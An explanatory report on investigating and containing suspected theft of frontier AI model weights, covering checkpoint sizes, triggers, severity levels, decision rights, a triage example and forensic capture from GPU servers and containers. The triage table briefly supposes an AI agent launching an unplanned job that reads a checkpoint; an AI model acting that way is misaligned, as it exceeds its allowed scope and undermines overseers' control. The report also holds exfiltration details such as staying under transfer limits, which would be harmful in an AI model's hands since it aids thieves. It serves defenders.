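# Responding to Suspected Theft of Frontier AI Model Weights: Investigation, Containment and Notification

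## Weights, checkpoints and what an investigation must find out

The weights of an artificial intelligence (AI) model are numbers set during training, and they contain what the model has learned. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, converts text into numbers, uses its weights in a long series of calculations on them, and converts the result back into text. The code that arranges the calculations is short by comparison, and anyone who has both the code and the weights can run the model without the company that made it. For that reason, frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, usually keep their weights secret. A developer that finds signs of an intruder near the weights has to find out what the intruder took, cut off the intruder's access and decide whom to warn, often before the evidence is complete.

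RAND (2024), an American nonprofit research organization, interviewed 32 experts for a study of how developers could protect their weights. According to the study, weights appeal to thieves because stealing them avoids the expense of developing a model. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, not counting the research behind them. A thief would still need only the model's architecture and computing power to run it. RAND put the computing cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The thief may be able to infer the architecture, the plan of how the weights fit together, from the weights.

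### Checkpoints and their size

Training a frontier model occupies thousands of machines for weeks or months, and some of them fail. The developer therefore saves the state of the model at intervals, so that it loses hours of work to a failure rather than the whole run. Each saved state is a checkpoint. Some checkpoints hold only the weights, which is enough to run the model. A training checkpoint also holds the state of the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights after each batch of training data. In a common arrangement, a training checkpoint takes up 14 bytes per weight: 2 for the form that the model computes with, 4 for a more precise master copy, and 8 for two running averages that guide the next adjustment.

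The illustrative cluster is an invented example used to convert these figures into file sizes. Its developer is training a model with 2 trillion parameters (here, another word for weights) on 2,048 servers. Each server has eight graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do the arithmetic, for a total of 16,384. A terabyte (TB) is a trillion bytes.

| What the file holds | Bytes per parameter | Size in the illustrative cluster |
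|---|---|---|
| Weights rounded to 4 bits each | 0.5 | 1 TB |
| Weights at 2 bytes each | 2 | 4 TB |
| Training checkpoint: weights and optimizer state | 14 | 28 TB |

Rounding the weights to 4 bits reduces accuracy somewhat, but developers often do it to run models more cheaply, and a thief can do it too. The rounded copy would fit on one server with eight 192-gigabyte (GB) GPUs, which have about 1.5 TB of memory in total. The full checkpoint is more useful to a thief who wants to resume the training run where it stopped. Someone who only wants to use the model doesn't need 24 of the 28 TB. An investigator who searches the network logs for a 28 TB transfer could overlook a working copy 28 times smaller.

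### Where copies accumulate

The training job saves its checkpoints to a parallel file system, which spreads storage over many servers so that thousands of machines can read and write at once. If every server in the illustrative cluster writes an equal share, one checkpoint consists of 2,048 pieces of about 14 GB each. A job scheduler, the program that assigns machines to tasks, starts the training and records which account ran which job on which machines. The job usually runs in containers, packages of software that start quickly on any suitable server and leave little behind when they end. An intruder's traces inside a container are therefore volatile evidence, which a shutdown, a restart or the next job on the same machine can destroy.

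Copies of the weights spread from the training storage to other systems. Developers archive older checkpoints in object storage, which is cheaper and lets machines retrieve files by name over a network. The inference servers, which answer users' requests, need the weights in memory and often keep a copy on nearby disks so they can restart quickly. RAND notes that commercial models have to stay available online, which limits how far a developer can isolate these machines. Researchers load checkpoints elsewhere to test, compress or adapt them. Many developers also rent their machines from cloud providers, so another company owns the storage and some of the logs. Contractors who host or adapt a model may also hold copies. The *Data security* page of Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for other businesses, lists models among the customer resources the company stores and encrypts.

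Stored files usually have two layers of encryption. A data key encrypts the file, and a master key encrypts the data key. The master key stays in a key-management service, which holds encryption keys and records each request to use them. A server that needs the weights sends the service a request to decrypt the data key, then decrypts the file itself. This protects the weights if someone steals a disk. It does much less against an intruder who has taken over an account with permission to load the model, because the intruder obtains the data key in the same way as a legitimate job, and the request looks ordinary in the service's log. The log also doesn't show how much data the server decrypted afterwards.

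More accounts tend to have permission to read the full weights than need it. RAND observes that most work with a model does not require free read access to the full weights, and a developer can instead let people use the model through an interface that resists copying. An investigator has to examine every account and machine that can reach the weights without going through such an interface.

### The four questions

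An investigation must find out whether someone read the weights without permission, whether that person gathered them for removal, whether the weights left the developer's control, and whether the copy is usable. Establishing one of these does not establish the next, and each requires different records.

Evidence that someone read the weights comes from the logs of the storage system, the job scheduler and the key-management service. Legitimate jobs read the weights all the time, so the investigator cannot identify a theft from the volume of data read alone. When the illustrative cluster restarts after a failure, its servers together read the whole 28 TB checkpoint, while a thief who copies the weights at 2 bytes each reads only a seventh as much. The investigator has to find a read by the wrong account, from the wrong machine or at a time when no job needed it, but operators of large file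 systems often leave detailed read logging off because it slows the storage down.

Gathering leaves traces on the machines. The intruder has to bring thousands of pieces together, and may compress them, encrypt them or round them to 4 bits before sending them. In the illustrative cluster, rounding alone means reading 4 TB and writing 1 TB, which uses processor time and disk space that somebody may notice. Temporary files, command histories and the memory of running programs can show what happened if the investigator reaches them before the next job overwrites them. An intruder can also skip this stage and send the pieces directly from where they are stored.

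Investigators rely mainly on network records to determine whether the weights left the organization. The usual evidence of exfiltration, the unauthorized movement of data out of an organization, is the flow record. This log entry shows which addresses connected, when, and how many bytes passed between them, but not what the data contained. A flow record of 1 TB sent to an unfamiliar address could reflect a stolen model or a research dataset sent to a partner. Someone who carries the weights out on a drive creates no flow record of data leaving the network.

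Whether the thief can use the weights depends on exactly what they have. A copy with a tenth of its pieces missing may not run, and an encrypted copy is useless without the data key, so the investigator compares the files taken with the files needed and checks the key-management log again. Missing code is less reassuring because, as RAND points out, a thief may be able to infer the architecture. Outside evidence, such as the model appearing for download, can also prove the loss immediately, but the developer may still not know how it happened.

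The answers determine whether a theft is suspected or confirmed. A theft is suspected when there is evidence of access that could have exposed the weights but no proof that they left. It is confirmed only when there is proof that an outsider, or an insider without permission, holds a usable copy. Even a flow record of a transfer that matches the size of the weights to the gigabyte is not enough if the thief may have taken encrypted files without the key.

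### How the loss differs from an ordinary data breach

In an ordinary data breach, each stolen record, such as a name or card number, does harm by itself. A thief who steals model weights needs nearly all of one very large object, because one percent of the weights is close to worthless. RAND considers this an advantage for the defender, since the size makes copying easier to monitor or prevent. Research secrets don't offer this advantage. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that the methods and know-how behind better models do not exist as a single file, and that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them.

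The loss is also permanent. A bank can cancel a card and a website can reset its passwords, which makes the stolen records much less valuable. A developer can't alter a thief's copy of the weights, and releasing a better model leaves the old one working as well as before. The harm also differs from that of a customer data breach. *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), a report by the Israeli news site ynet, describes a fear that hostile groups could run the models without supervision and without some of the developer's safety mechanisms, not that users' conversations would leak. Investigators may have no list of affected customers to start from.

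Copying weights leaves the original in place, so the service keeps running and no file goes missing. If monitoring raises no alarm, the developer may first hear of the theft from someone else, months after the most useful logs have expired.

### Distillation and unauthorized use

News reports about "stolen" AI often concern distillation, in which a company puts many questions to someone else's model and trains its own model on the answers. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, names six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. According to the agencies, these companies began by late 2024 and extracted billions of tokens from American models over millions of exchanges. The agencies say they used ordinary APIs, cloud services and a gray market of resellers.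 Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, calls this "theft via distillation" in a remark quoted by the law and policy journal Just Security.

Investigating distillation is different from investigating the theft of weights. Distillation produces a new model with its own weights, and the evidence for it is in customer accounts and request logs. The agencies advise developers to look for new accounts that run at maximum usage from the start, and to alter the answers that suspected distillers receive. Neither measure would affect someone who has the weights, because they no longer need the developer's servers. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, has argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time. A complete copy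 of the weights, by contrast, is the same model with the same abilities.

Unauthorized use of a hosted model is a third kind of incident. In April 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, confirmed after an outside tip that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key. The key let them reach Mythos Preview, then one of the company's most capable models, for about two weeks. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning of it, and nobody took weights. Anthropic could act that quickly because the model never left its servers, so closing the access route ended the use. Criminals sell similar access in a practice called LLMjacking. They steal keys, resell use of the model and leave the victim with the bill. 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險：Fireworks AI資料外洩波及模型權重與訓練資料*,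 cites research by Google's security teams that puts the cost at up to $100,000 in a single day.

### What the public record shows

An intrusion that begins as one kind of incident can turn into another, as happened at Fireworks AI in autumn 2026. On October 6 the company found that someone was using its internal credentials. According to 林, it said in its first notice that it had detected no unauthorized access to customers' models or datasets. On October 24 intruders got in again through an outside cloud provider and ran their own workload on the company's development machines. On November 9 Fireworks told customers that the early October breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026).

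Public accounts of the case leave most of the four questions open. Claims Journal writes that the intruders accessed data, while Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, writes that they stole it. The word "incomplete" is also ambiguous, since it could mean part of a finished model, which might not run, or all of an unfinished one, which might run quite well. 林 translates it into Chinese as "incomplete", and 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, as "unfinished". The models belonged to Fireworks' customers, and these reports do not identify any of them as a frontier model.

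Few leaks or thefts of frontier weights are publicly known. RAND counted one case, "arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024. No confirmed theft of a complete frontier model appears to have become public since then, up to early December 2026. The 2024 American indictment of a former Google engineer, which Axios mentions, concerned AI trade secrets, a much wider category than weights. The latest reports describe vulnerability rather than theft. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes assessments that place both companies at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels, too low to stop skilled state hackers reliably. Anthropic disputes the assessments, saying that RAND made them without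 access to its internal systems. Because weights can be copied with few noticeable signs, the lack of public cases is only weak evidence that no theft has taken place.

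## Writing the playbook and deciding who may act

A playbook is a written procedure for one kind of incident, with triggers, steps and named decision-makers. Most security teams have playbooks for ransomware and hijacked email accounts, but none of the main public standards contains one for stolen weights. A frontier developer therefore has to build its own from more general guidance, preferably before the first suspected theft. CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, had to write a response plan during an incident and later said it had "missed" the chance to prepare one, according to kamal (2026), in *US cyber agency CISA had to build its incident playbook*.

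### What the standards cover

The usual starting point is *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), which the US standards agency NIST published as SP 800-61 Revision 3. It organizes incident response under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. It drops the detailed instructions of the 2012 edition because such details now change too often and vary too much between organizations. A developer can still take the framework of a policy from it, including which roles may disconnect or shut down equipment and what counts as an incident. It does not discuss model weights. It suggests recoverability as one factor for ranking incidents, and stolen weights get the worst possible score on that factor because restoring a backup does not undo the theft.

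The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) comes closer. The coalition, an industry group, lists the theft of weights and architecture as a type of incident, but its example is someone reverse engineering a chatbot to copy its behavior, which is closer to distillation. The framework includes six sample playbooks in a format called CACAO, which software can read and partly carry out. None covers stolen weights. The nearest deals with an intruder who steals cloud credentials and copies stored files. That playbook disables the keys and examines the storage logs three steps later, although the coalition's general advice is to make forensic copies before containment. It also sets no deadlines. Five of the six samples use a "decision" step that is missing from the coalition's list of CACAO step types, so a developer would probably have to correct them before software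 could run them.

MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of techniques attackers use against AI systems. *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli et al., 2026) describes it as a vocabulary for classifying what investigators observe. Shared labels help a developer compare findings with another company or a government agency, but they don't specify who should act or when. The coalition's tables apply the ATLAS label for model extraction to repeated queries and indirect leaks, not to an intruder copying checkpoint files.

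Weight theft tends to fall outside definitions of an AI incident as well. Meghnagi and colleagues define an AI security incident by its AI-specific method of attack, which would exclude someone who copies a checkpoint with a stolen password. In *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, Brennen (2026) defines an AI incident as one caused by an AI system's undesirable or unexpected behavior, but a stolen model may have behaved as expected. A developer that sorts incidents by these definitions could send a weight theft to a team with no plan for it.

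Official guidance published in 2026 has not filled the gap. As of May, NIST planned to update its response practices for attacks on AI, and Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, asked which example incidents would justify new guidance. NIST (2026) also planned to publish a series by early 2027 that includes a volume of security controls for AI developers. Despite its name, CISA's AI playbook is, by the agency's own description, about voluntarily sharing incident information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) recommends playbooks, tested escalation procedures and existing relationships with outside helpers, but gives no steps for stolen weights. However, the forum's members, which include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, have agreed to share information about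 unauthorized access to models, so a victim has a way to warn the others.

### Triggers and severity levels

Triggers are the events that oblige someone to open a case. Since the standards set no triggers, severity levels or time limits for stolen weights, those that follow are illustrative. A developer running the illustrative cluster could open a case when:

- an account or machine reads more than 5 percent of a checkpoint's 2,048 pieces and the scheduler shows no matching job;
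- an account or machine that has never used a checkpoint's data key asks the key-management service for it;
- a machine that can read the weights sends more than 100 GB outside the company in a day;
- someone may have stolen a credential that can load the weights;
- an outsider reports signs of a leak.

Counting pieces is safer than counting bytes. If the file format allows partial reads, a thief who wants only the weights can skip most of each piece, but still has to open all 2,048. A thief could also stay just under the 100 GB limit and remove a 1 TB copy in a little over ten days, so the developer also needs a running total over several weeks.

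Reports from outsiders deserve the same urgency as automatic alarms. According to the coalition's case study, an intruder took data on more than 106 million people from the bank Capital One in 2019. The bank had logs of the activity but learned of the breach from an outsider.

Severity levels determine whom the team wakes and what those people may do. Meghnagi and colleagues describe a method from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guides. The method scores an incident from 1 to 4 in five categories, such as availability and the confidentiality of intellectual property, and uses the highest score. Stolen weights would correctly score a 4 even if the service kept running normally. But a team that scores what might have happened would also give a 4 to a single suspicious read. Levels based on the four questions distinguish such a read from an actual theft.

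| Level | What the evidence shows | Status | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A trigger has fired and nobody has explained it | Alert | The on-call engineer investigates against a deadline |
| 2 | Someone read the weights without permission, or had the access to do so and no record rules it out | Suspected theft | The engineer declares an incident and calls the incident lead, who brings in a lawyer and outside investigators |
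| 3 | Someone gathered the weights for removal, or a matching amount of data left | Suspected theft | The lead informs the chief executive, and the company calls the government |
| 4 | An outsider, or an insider without permission, holds a usable copy | Confirmed theft | The company starts its plan for a confirmed theft |

A missing log does not count as a "no". Nelson and colleagues recommend applying incident criteria to both known and assumed characteristics of the activity. If an intruder controlled an account that could read the weights, and the storage system kept no log of reads, the case belongs at level 2.

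### The first hour

Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, a 1 TB copy leaves in about 13 minutes and a 4 TB copy in about 53. A developer that gathers all its evidence before acting may lose the model in the meantime, but switching the machines off destroys volatile evidence. A reasonable compromise is to block the machines' traffic to the outside and leave them running. The intruder may notice the block, and the investigators lose the chance to watch the connection, but the memory survives. The first hour could then go as follows:

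1. The on-call engineer blocks outbound traffic from the suspect machines, if the block is not already in place.
2. The incident lead takes charge, moves the team to a separate communication channel and starts a timed log of every action.
3. An administrator suspends the automatic deletion of logs and stops the scheduler from giving the machines to other jobs.
4. Investigators copy the machines' memory and other volatile evidence.
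5. A lawyer records when the company discovered the problem, because legal deadlines may run from that moment.
6. The investigators list everything else the intruder's accounts could reach, and the lead decides whether to widen the block.
7. The lead reassesses the severity level and sets a time for the next review.

An intruder with administrator rights may be reading the company's chat and email, so the team needs an out-of-band channel that does not depend on the company's login system, network or laptops. This can be as simple as phones with a messaging app whose accounts are not linked to work addresses. Team members keep the numbers on paper and use an agreed phrase to identify one another, since software can imitate a colleague's voice. If the developer sets this up only after an alarm, it may have to send the invitations through the system the intruder is watching.

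Some responders will want to leave the intruder active to learn more. Brennen lists this choice, "surveillance vs. interdiction", among nine topics that a response policy should address. Nelson and colleagues advise consulting the legal department before delaying containment, because the attacker could break into other systems in the meantime. When weights are at stake, the developer has little reason to watch the intruder before closing every route by which the weights could leave.

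### Evidence custody and legal privilege

A chain of custody records who collected each piece of evidence, where and when they collected it, and who has held it since. Nelson and colleagues note that responders may not need this formality for every incident, since most malware cases never lead to a prosecution. A theft of weights could lead to one, or to a government accusation against a foreign state, so custody records should begin at level 2. The collector also calculates a hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and stores the hash separately.

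The coalition's list of evidence to preserve includes copies of the model weights, which are useful if an attacker may have tampered with the model. After a suspected theft, though, making another 28 TB copy mainly creates another target for thieves. The investigators can instead lock the original checkpoint so that it can't be changed or deleted, and record the hashes of its 2,048 pieces.

Legal privilege affects who commissions the investigation. In the United States, it generally lets a company keep its communications with lawyers for legal advice confidential, as well as much of the material it prepares for expected litigation. Hiring investigators through a lawyer does not guarantee this protection. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to hand over the forensic report on its breach, finding that the bank would have commissioned a similar report for business reasons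 anyway. A developer can reduce the risk of disclosure by having its response team keep a factual log and repair the systems, while a lawyer hires investigators under a separate contract to help with legal advice. The underlying facts are not privileged in either case, and privilege does not excuse the company from notifying anyone.

### Who may act

Meghnagi and colleagues observe that an AI incident has at least four natural owners: the security operations center, the AI platform team, the owner of the application, and the privacy or legal office. Without clear responsibilities, they warn, no one responds. The coalition's sample table makes an incident commander accountable for declaring an incident and for taking a model offline. It does not cover stopping a training run, or what happens if the commander doesn't answer the phone. An illustrative set of decision rights for weight theft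 could look like this:

| Action | Who may order it | If that person is unreachable |
|---|---|---|
| Block outside traffic from particular machines | On-call security engineer, alone | Second on-call engineer, after 5 minutes |
| Isolate the whole cluster | Incident lead | Deputy lead, after 10 minutes |
| Stop a training run | Incident lead, after consulting the head of training | The lead decides without the head of training after 15 minutes; the deputy replaces an absent lead after 10 |
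| Revoke all access, including employees' | Head of security | Chief technology officer, after 15 minutes |
| Call the government | Head of security or general counsel | Incident lead, after 30 minutes |

At an assumed $2.50 per GPU-hour, stopping the training run on the illustrative cluster of 16,384 GPUs costs about $41,000 an hour. A mistaken six-hour stop would waste about $250,000, which is small next to the reported $78 million cost of training GPT-4, so one person can reasonably take that risk at night. Revoking all access is harder to reverse and can lock out the responders, so the developer needs emergency accounts whose credentials it keeps offline.

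Nelson and colleagues recommend that designated people contact law enforcement according to criteria in the response plan and with management's approval. Executives can approve the call in advance by signing the playbook, so that responders don't have to reach one of them outside working hours. If a cloud provider owns the machines, the contract should state who may disconnect them and whether the provider may act on its own.

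If a person's account appears in the alert, or if they manage the suspect, their decision rights should pass immediately to the next in line. This has to be automatic, because a junior engineer is unlikely to accuse a superior in the middle of the night. The others do not tell the person until the acting lead and a lawyer agree. If the incident lead is the suspect, the on-call engineer calls the deputy and the general counsel. If the general counsel is the suspect, the engineer calls a named board member. A suspect who administers the logs could erase them, so the developer should send copies to storage that its ordinary administrators cannot alter.

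### Triage of a Sunday-morning alert

Suppose that at 03:00 on a Sunday a service account, which is used by programs rather than people, starts reading every piece of the newest checkpoint in the illustrative cluster. A single server with a 400-gigabit connection to storage could read all 28 TB in under ten minutes, so the read may be over before anyone opens the alert. The alert reaches the on-call engineer at 03:05. By 03:10 the engineer has blocked outside traffic from the machines involved and starts checking for innocent explanations.

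| Innocent explanation | Check | Sign that it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Training restarted after a failure | The scheduler shows a failed machine and a restart just before 03:00 | One server read every shard, when each server should have read its own share |
| A backup was running | The backup timetable lists the job | The copy went to unfamiliar storage |
| A program was checking the files for damage | The program logged a result for each shard | The same machine wrote large new files |
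| A team was converting the model for testing or public use | A request names the person and the output folder, and that person confirms it by phone | The folder is empty |
| An engineer or an AI agent started an unplanned job | The scheduler shows who submitted it, and that person or the agent's supervisor explains it | Nobody recognizes the job |
| The company was testing its own defenses | The manager who holds the test schedule confirms it | The test did not include this account |

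An explanation should cover the account, machine, time and destination of any copy, and a record in a second system should support it. Otherwise an intruder could hide the theft by redirecting a real backup. Two people can make these checks in half an hour, so the deadline is 03:35, and the engineer may not extend it. A flow record showing 1 TB sent to an unfamiliar address would raise the case to level 3 immediately.

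In this example, the scheduler shows no restart, the backup ended on Saturday evening, and one server did all the reading. The account belongs to the team that converts models, but its engineer does not answer the phone. At 03:35 the on-call engineer declares a level 2 incident and calls the incident lead. If the lead has not answered by 03:45, the deputy takes over.

The engineer who ran the conversion might call back at 08:00 and say the job was legitimate. The lead should not close the case on that alone, because an intruder could have used the same account. The lead checks that the converted files exist, that their size is right and that nothing else left the server before the block began. If all three checks pass, the false alarm has disrupted some people's sleep and blocked traffic on one machine for about five hours. The team can then require advance notice of such conversions so the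 next one does not set off the same alert.

### Closing the case

Nelson and colleagues recommend setting criteria for the end of recovery and completing a report on the incident, the response and the lessons learned. Restored service is a common criterion, but it is a poor one for stolen weights because the service may never have stopped. Before declaring recovery complete, the developer should require an answer to each of the four questions, with evidence, or a written explanation of why it can't be answered. It should also have closed the intruder's way in, replaced the exposed keys, sent any required notices and found no further sign of the intruder for a set period, such as 30 days. The head of security and the general counsel can then jointly sign off on closing the incident, unless either is a suspect. The coalition suggests holding a review within one to two weeks after the incident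 is resolved.

Some cases will end without a clear answer. If someone read the weights and the network logs for that night have expired, the developer cannot show whether a copy left its network. It should record the outcome as undetermined, continue to treat the case as a suspected theft and keep the evidence. The playbook should list the events that would reopen such a case, such as the model appearing for download or another company reporting the same intruder.

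## Capturing evidence from GPU servers and containers

Much of the evidence of what an intruder did on a GPU server is volatile, so investigators collect the shortest-lived evidence first. *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (Brezinski and Killalea, 2002) calls this the order of volatility. Its example starts with the processor's registers and cache and moves through memory, temporary files and disks to archived media. The guidelines do not cover GPUs, so investigators need a longer list for a training server.

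| Evidence | What it can show | What destroys it | Tools and their maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | Weights, and the data of any program using the GPU | The end of the program, a GPU reset, a restart | Tools for single programs; no general tool for the whole memory |
| Host (main) memory | Programs, passwords, encryption keys, recent commands | A restart; normal use overwrites it gradually | Mature, but newer Linux protections block older tools |
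| Processes and network connections | Who is running what, and which addresses it contacts | The end of the process or connection | Mature, but an intruder can falsify the output |
| Container layers | Files that a job created or changed | Deletion of the container | Works in common software, if set up beforehand |
| Local disks | Cached weights, temporary files, logs | Reinstallation, new data | Mature |
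| Firmware and management controllers | Changes beneath the operating system, remote logins and restarts | Firmware updates, new log entries | Mostly manufacturers' own tools |

Brezinski and Killalea advise investigators to collect evidence before analyzing it and to run their own programs from read-only media. They also warn that disconnecting a machine can trigger a hidden program that wipes the evidence. Blocking outbound traffic in the first hour carries that risk, so investigators should start copying memory immediately afterward.

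### GPU memory

During training, the weights are in the GPUs' own memory, which is separate from the server's host memory. If a thief uses a GPU to round the weights to 4 bits, the intermediate results are in GPU memory too, and host memory alone may not reveal that the rounding took place. *The impact of GPU-assisted malware on memory forensics* (Villani, Balzarotti and di Pietro, 2015) showed on Intel GPUs that malware could hide some of its behavior by moving computation to the GPU.

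Tools for copying a GPU's entire memory are immature. *A step in a new direction* (Bowen, Case and colleagues, 2024) says that most research on GPU forensics dates from 2015, and leaves the problem to future work. The only solution it cites that works from inside the operating system is a patch for a single version of NVIDIA's driver, which NVIDIA wrote for a 2015 forensics contest. Other tools run as ordinary programs and alter the memory they are copying.

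Copying the GPU memory of one program is more practical. *AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues, 2024) tested this with five kinds of small model, each in six versions of the AI software packages TensorFlow and PyTorch. Each model ran on a machine with 16 GB of host memory and one consumer GPU. The researchers copied the host memory, then immediately used NVIDIA's debugger to copy the program's GPU memory. Their tool recovered all 30 models from these paired copies, with every weight intact and exactly the same accuracy as the originals. Recovery took from 74 seconds to almost six hours.

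The tool needed both images because the GPU memory held the weights as unlabeled rows of numbers, and only the host memory showed where each part of the model began. *Vulnerable GPU Memory Management* (2016) describes a similar obstacle to recovering pictures from GPU memory, which keeps no descriptive data about them. The largest model that Oygenblik and colleagues recovered had 95 million weights, about 21,000 times fewer than the model in the illustrative cluster, so their timings are of little use for estimating how long a frontier model would take.

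The debugger method also requires preparation. It uses a channel that NVIDIA's CUDA software creates when the program starts, and triggering the copy stops the program. A newer method freezes the program and can resume it later. Stoyanov, Spišaková and colleagues (2025), in *CRIUgpu*, added GPU support to CRIU, an open-source tool that saves the state of running Linux programs. On an NVIDIA GPU, it works in three steps:

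1. CRIU blocks new CUDA calls and waits for current work to finish, by default for up to 10 seconds.
2. The driver copies the program's GPU memory into host memory and releases the GPU.
3. CRIU saves the frozen program's host memory, which now includes the GPU data, to disk.

Saving a training job for an 8-billion-parameter model, with 54 GB of GPU memory in use, took Stoyanov and colleagues about 77 seconds on one H100 GPU. At that rate, a server with 1.5 TB of GPU memory would need about 37 minutes, though a modern server could be faster because their machines had slow hard disks. However, saving GPU memory this way could overwrite up to 1.5 TB of free host memory, including remnants of programs that have ended. Unless the job is about to end, investigators should therefore usually copy host memory first, even though GPU memory is more volatile.

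When the paper appeared, the method worked only within a single server and did not support NCCL, the NVIDIA library that connects GPUs across a training run, so it is better suited to freezing an intruder's job than the training run. In the Sunday-morning example, one server read the entire checkpoint. Investigators could freeze the suspect job there without touching the other 2,047 servers, provided that server was not also part of the training run.

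### Host memory, processes and connections

Host memory is often the most useful evidence on the machine. It can hold access credentials and encryption keys (Rzepka, Ottmann and colleagues, 2025, *A scenario-based quality assessment of memory acquisition tools and its investigative implications*). The credentials show which other systems the intruder could have entered, and the keys may unlock files that the intruder encrypted before removing them. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026) reports that a running model's process memory contains its weights, prompts and answers. The study also found that the command history for llama.cpp, a program for running models, contains the path to the model file. An intruder can easily clear that history.

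Ending a program makes its data harder to recover but does not necessarily erase all of it. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) planted unique markers in prompts to a 9-billion-parameter model that ran partly on a GPU, and found nine markers in host memory after one request. After the model was shut down, the study found none in the memory regions it examined, but it did not test whether the physical memory still held the text. An investigator who arrives after a suspicious job has ended should therefore still copy the whole memory, provided nobody has restarted the server.

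Security settings on the server can prevent memory capture. Oliveri, Cavenati and colleagues (2026) report in *LEMON* that two standard Linux tools, LiME and Microsoft's AVML, no longer work on systems with strict protections such as Secure Boot and kernel lockdown. Turning the protections off requires a restart, which typically destroys the memory's contents. Their tool, also called LEMON, uses eBPF, a Linux feature for running small programs inside the operating system's core. It needs no advance installation and can send the memory image over the network. A developer should still test it on its own servers, since a local security policy may also restrict eBPF.

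Copying 2 TB of memory takes time, and a running server keeps changing that memory during the copy. As a result, one part of the image may show the result of an event while another part lacks its cause. Rzepka and colleagues examined images from four Windows tools and found averages of 11 to 50 such contradictions, depending on the tool and the task, compared with none in an ideal snapshot. Linux training servers may give different results, but an investigator should not treat a missing trace in one image as proof that something did not happen.

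Host memory also contains the NVIDIA driver's records of GPU use. Bowen and colleagues wrote programs to find these records with Volatility, a widely used memory-analysis package. On one desktop GPU, their mapping tool found all 171 record types they were looking for, along with 19 false matches. A driver feature called GPU accounting can list past processes with their start and end times, but it is off by default, and the open-source version of the driver that the researchers studied had no way to turn it on.

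Investigators can list running processes and network connections in seconds with ordinary commands. An intruder with administrator rights can make those commands omit entries, so investigators should compare the output with the memory image and with a source outside the server's operating system.

### Inspecting memory from a network processor

Some GPU servers have a network card with its own processor and operating system. The card can read host memory without a monitoring program on the host. NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service Guide* describes a service that does this on BlueField-3 cards. The service reports running programs and their hashes, opened files, network connections and the GPUs that each workload uses. It also raises an alert if someone clears the history of Bash, a common Linux command line. An intruder who has taken over the host can't simply switch this monitoring off, as long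 as the card has separate credentials.

The service reads selected parts of memory at intervals instead of producing a full image, so it may miss a program that starts and ends between two readings. The developer must also install it before an incident. One necessary memory setting takes effect only after a restart, so turning it on during an investigation could erase the contents of the host's memory. The service does not send results to another system by default, and the card deletes old local logs as new ones arrive. NVIDIA also offers App Shield, a software library that developers can use to build similar tools.

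### Containers, disks and firmware

A container usually consists of read-only layers that many jobs share and one writable layer that records its own job's changes. The writable layer may contain the intruder's programs or a partly assembled copy of the weights, but it is usually deleted when the scheduler removes the finished container.

Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing containers, can save a running container for forensic analysis. The saved copy is also called a checkpoint, but it is unrelated to model checkpoints. An administrator sends a request to the management program on the server, which passes it through the container software to CRIU (Kubernetes, 2022). CRIU saves the processes, and the container software packs them into an archive with the changed files. The container can keep running afterwards. According to the CRIU project, the function has been on by default since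 Kubernetes version 1.30.

Kubernetes' *KEP-2008*, the design proposal for container checkpointing, states that usually only cluster administrators can use the feature, and only from the server itself. A checkpoint request fails if the container software doesn't support it. The archive goes onto the server's own disk, where it may overwrite deleted files and an intruder could find it, so investigators should move it elsewhere immediately. Capturing GPU memory also requires a suitable driver and CRIU's GPU plugin. A demonstration by Kubernetes (2023) uses a small test container, so it is little guide to checkpointing a job with terabytes of memory.

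Data on local disks survives a loss of power, so investigators can copy it after capturing the memory. The disks may hold cached weights, temporary files and logs that the server never sent elsewhere. On solid-state drives, automatic cleanup can permanently erase deleted files within minutes. Investigators normally make a complete copy of each disk and work only on a second copy. If the disks are large, it is often quicker to replace them and store the originals. Before shutting down a server with encrypted disks, investigators should make sure they have the key.

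Most servers also have a baseboard management controller, a small computer that lets administrators restart or reinstall the machine remotely. Its log can show an unexpected login or restart, and the entries remain after the main system is reinstalled. The log holds few entries, so investigators should export it before doing anything that adds many more. An intruder may also have altered the firmware of the controller, a disk or a network card. Investigators check for this by comparing the firmware with a known good version from the manufacturer. If the controller itself might be compromised, they need to read its memory chip directly, because altered firmware could return a clean copy.

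### Keeping evidence on a training cluster

Training clusters recover from failures automatically, which can destroy evidence. Stoyanov and colleagues cite a training run on 16,000 GPUs with 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. A crash caused by an intruder can look like another hardware fault. After a failure, the scheduler typically moves the job to other machines. A separate repair system may then reset the failed server's GPUs, restart it and reinstall its software, erasing most of the evidence in the table.

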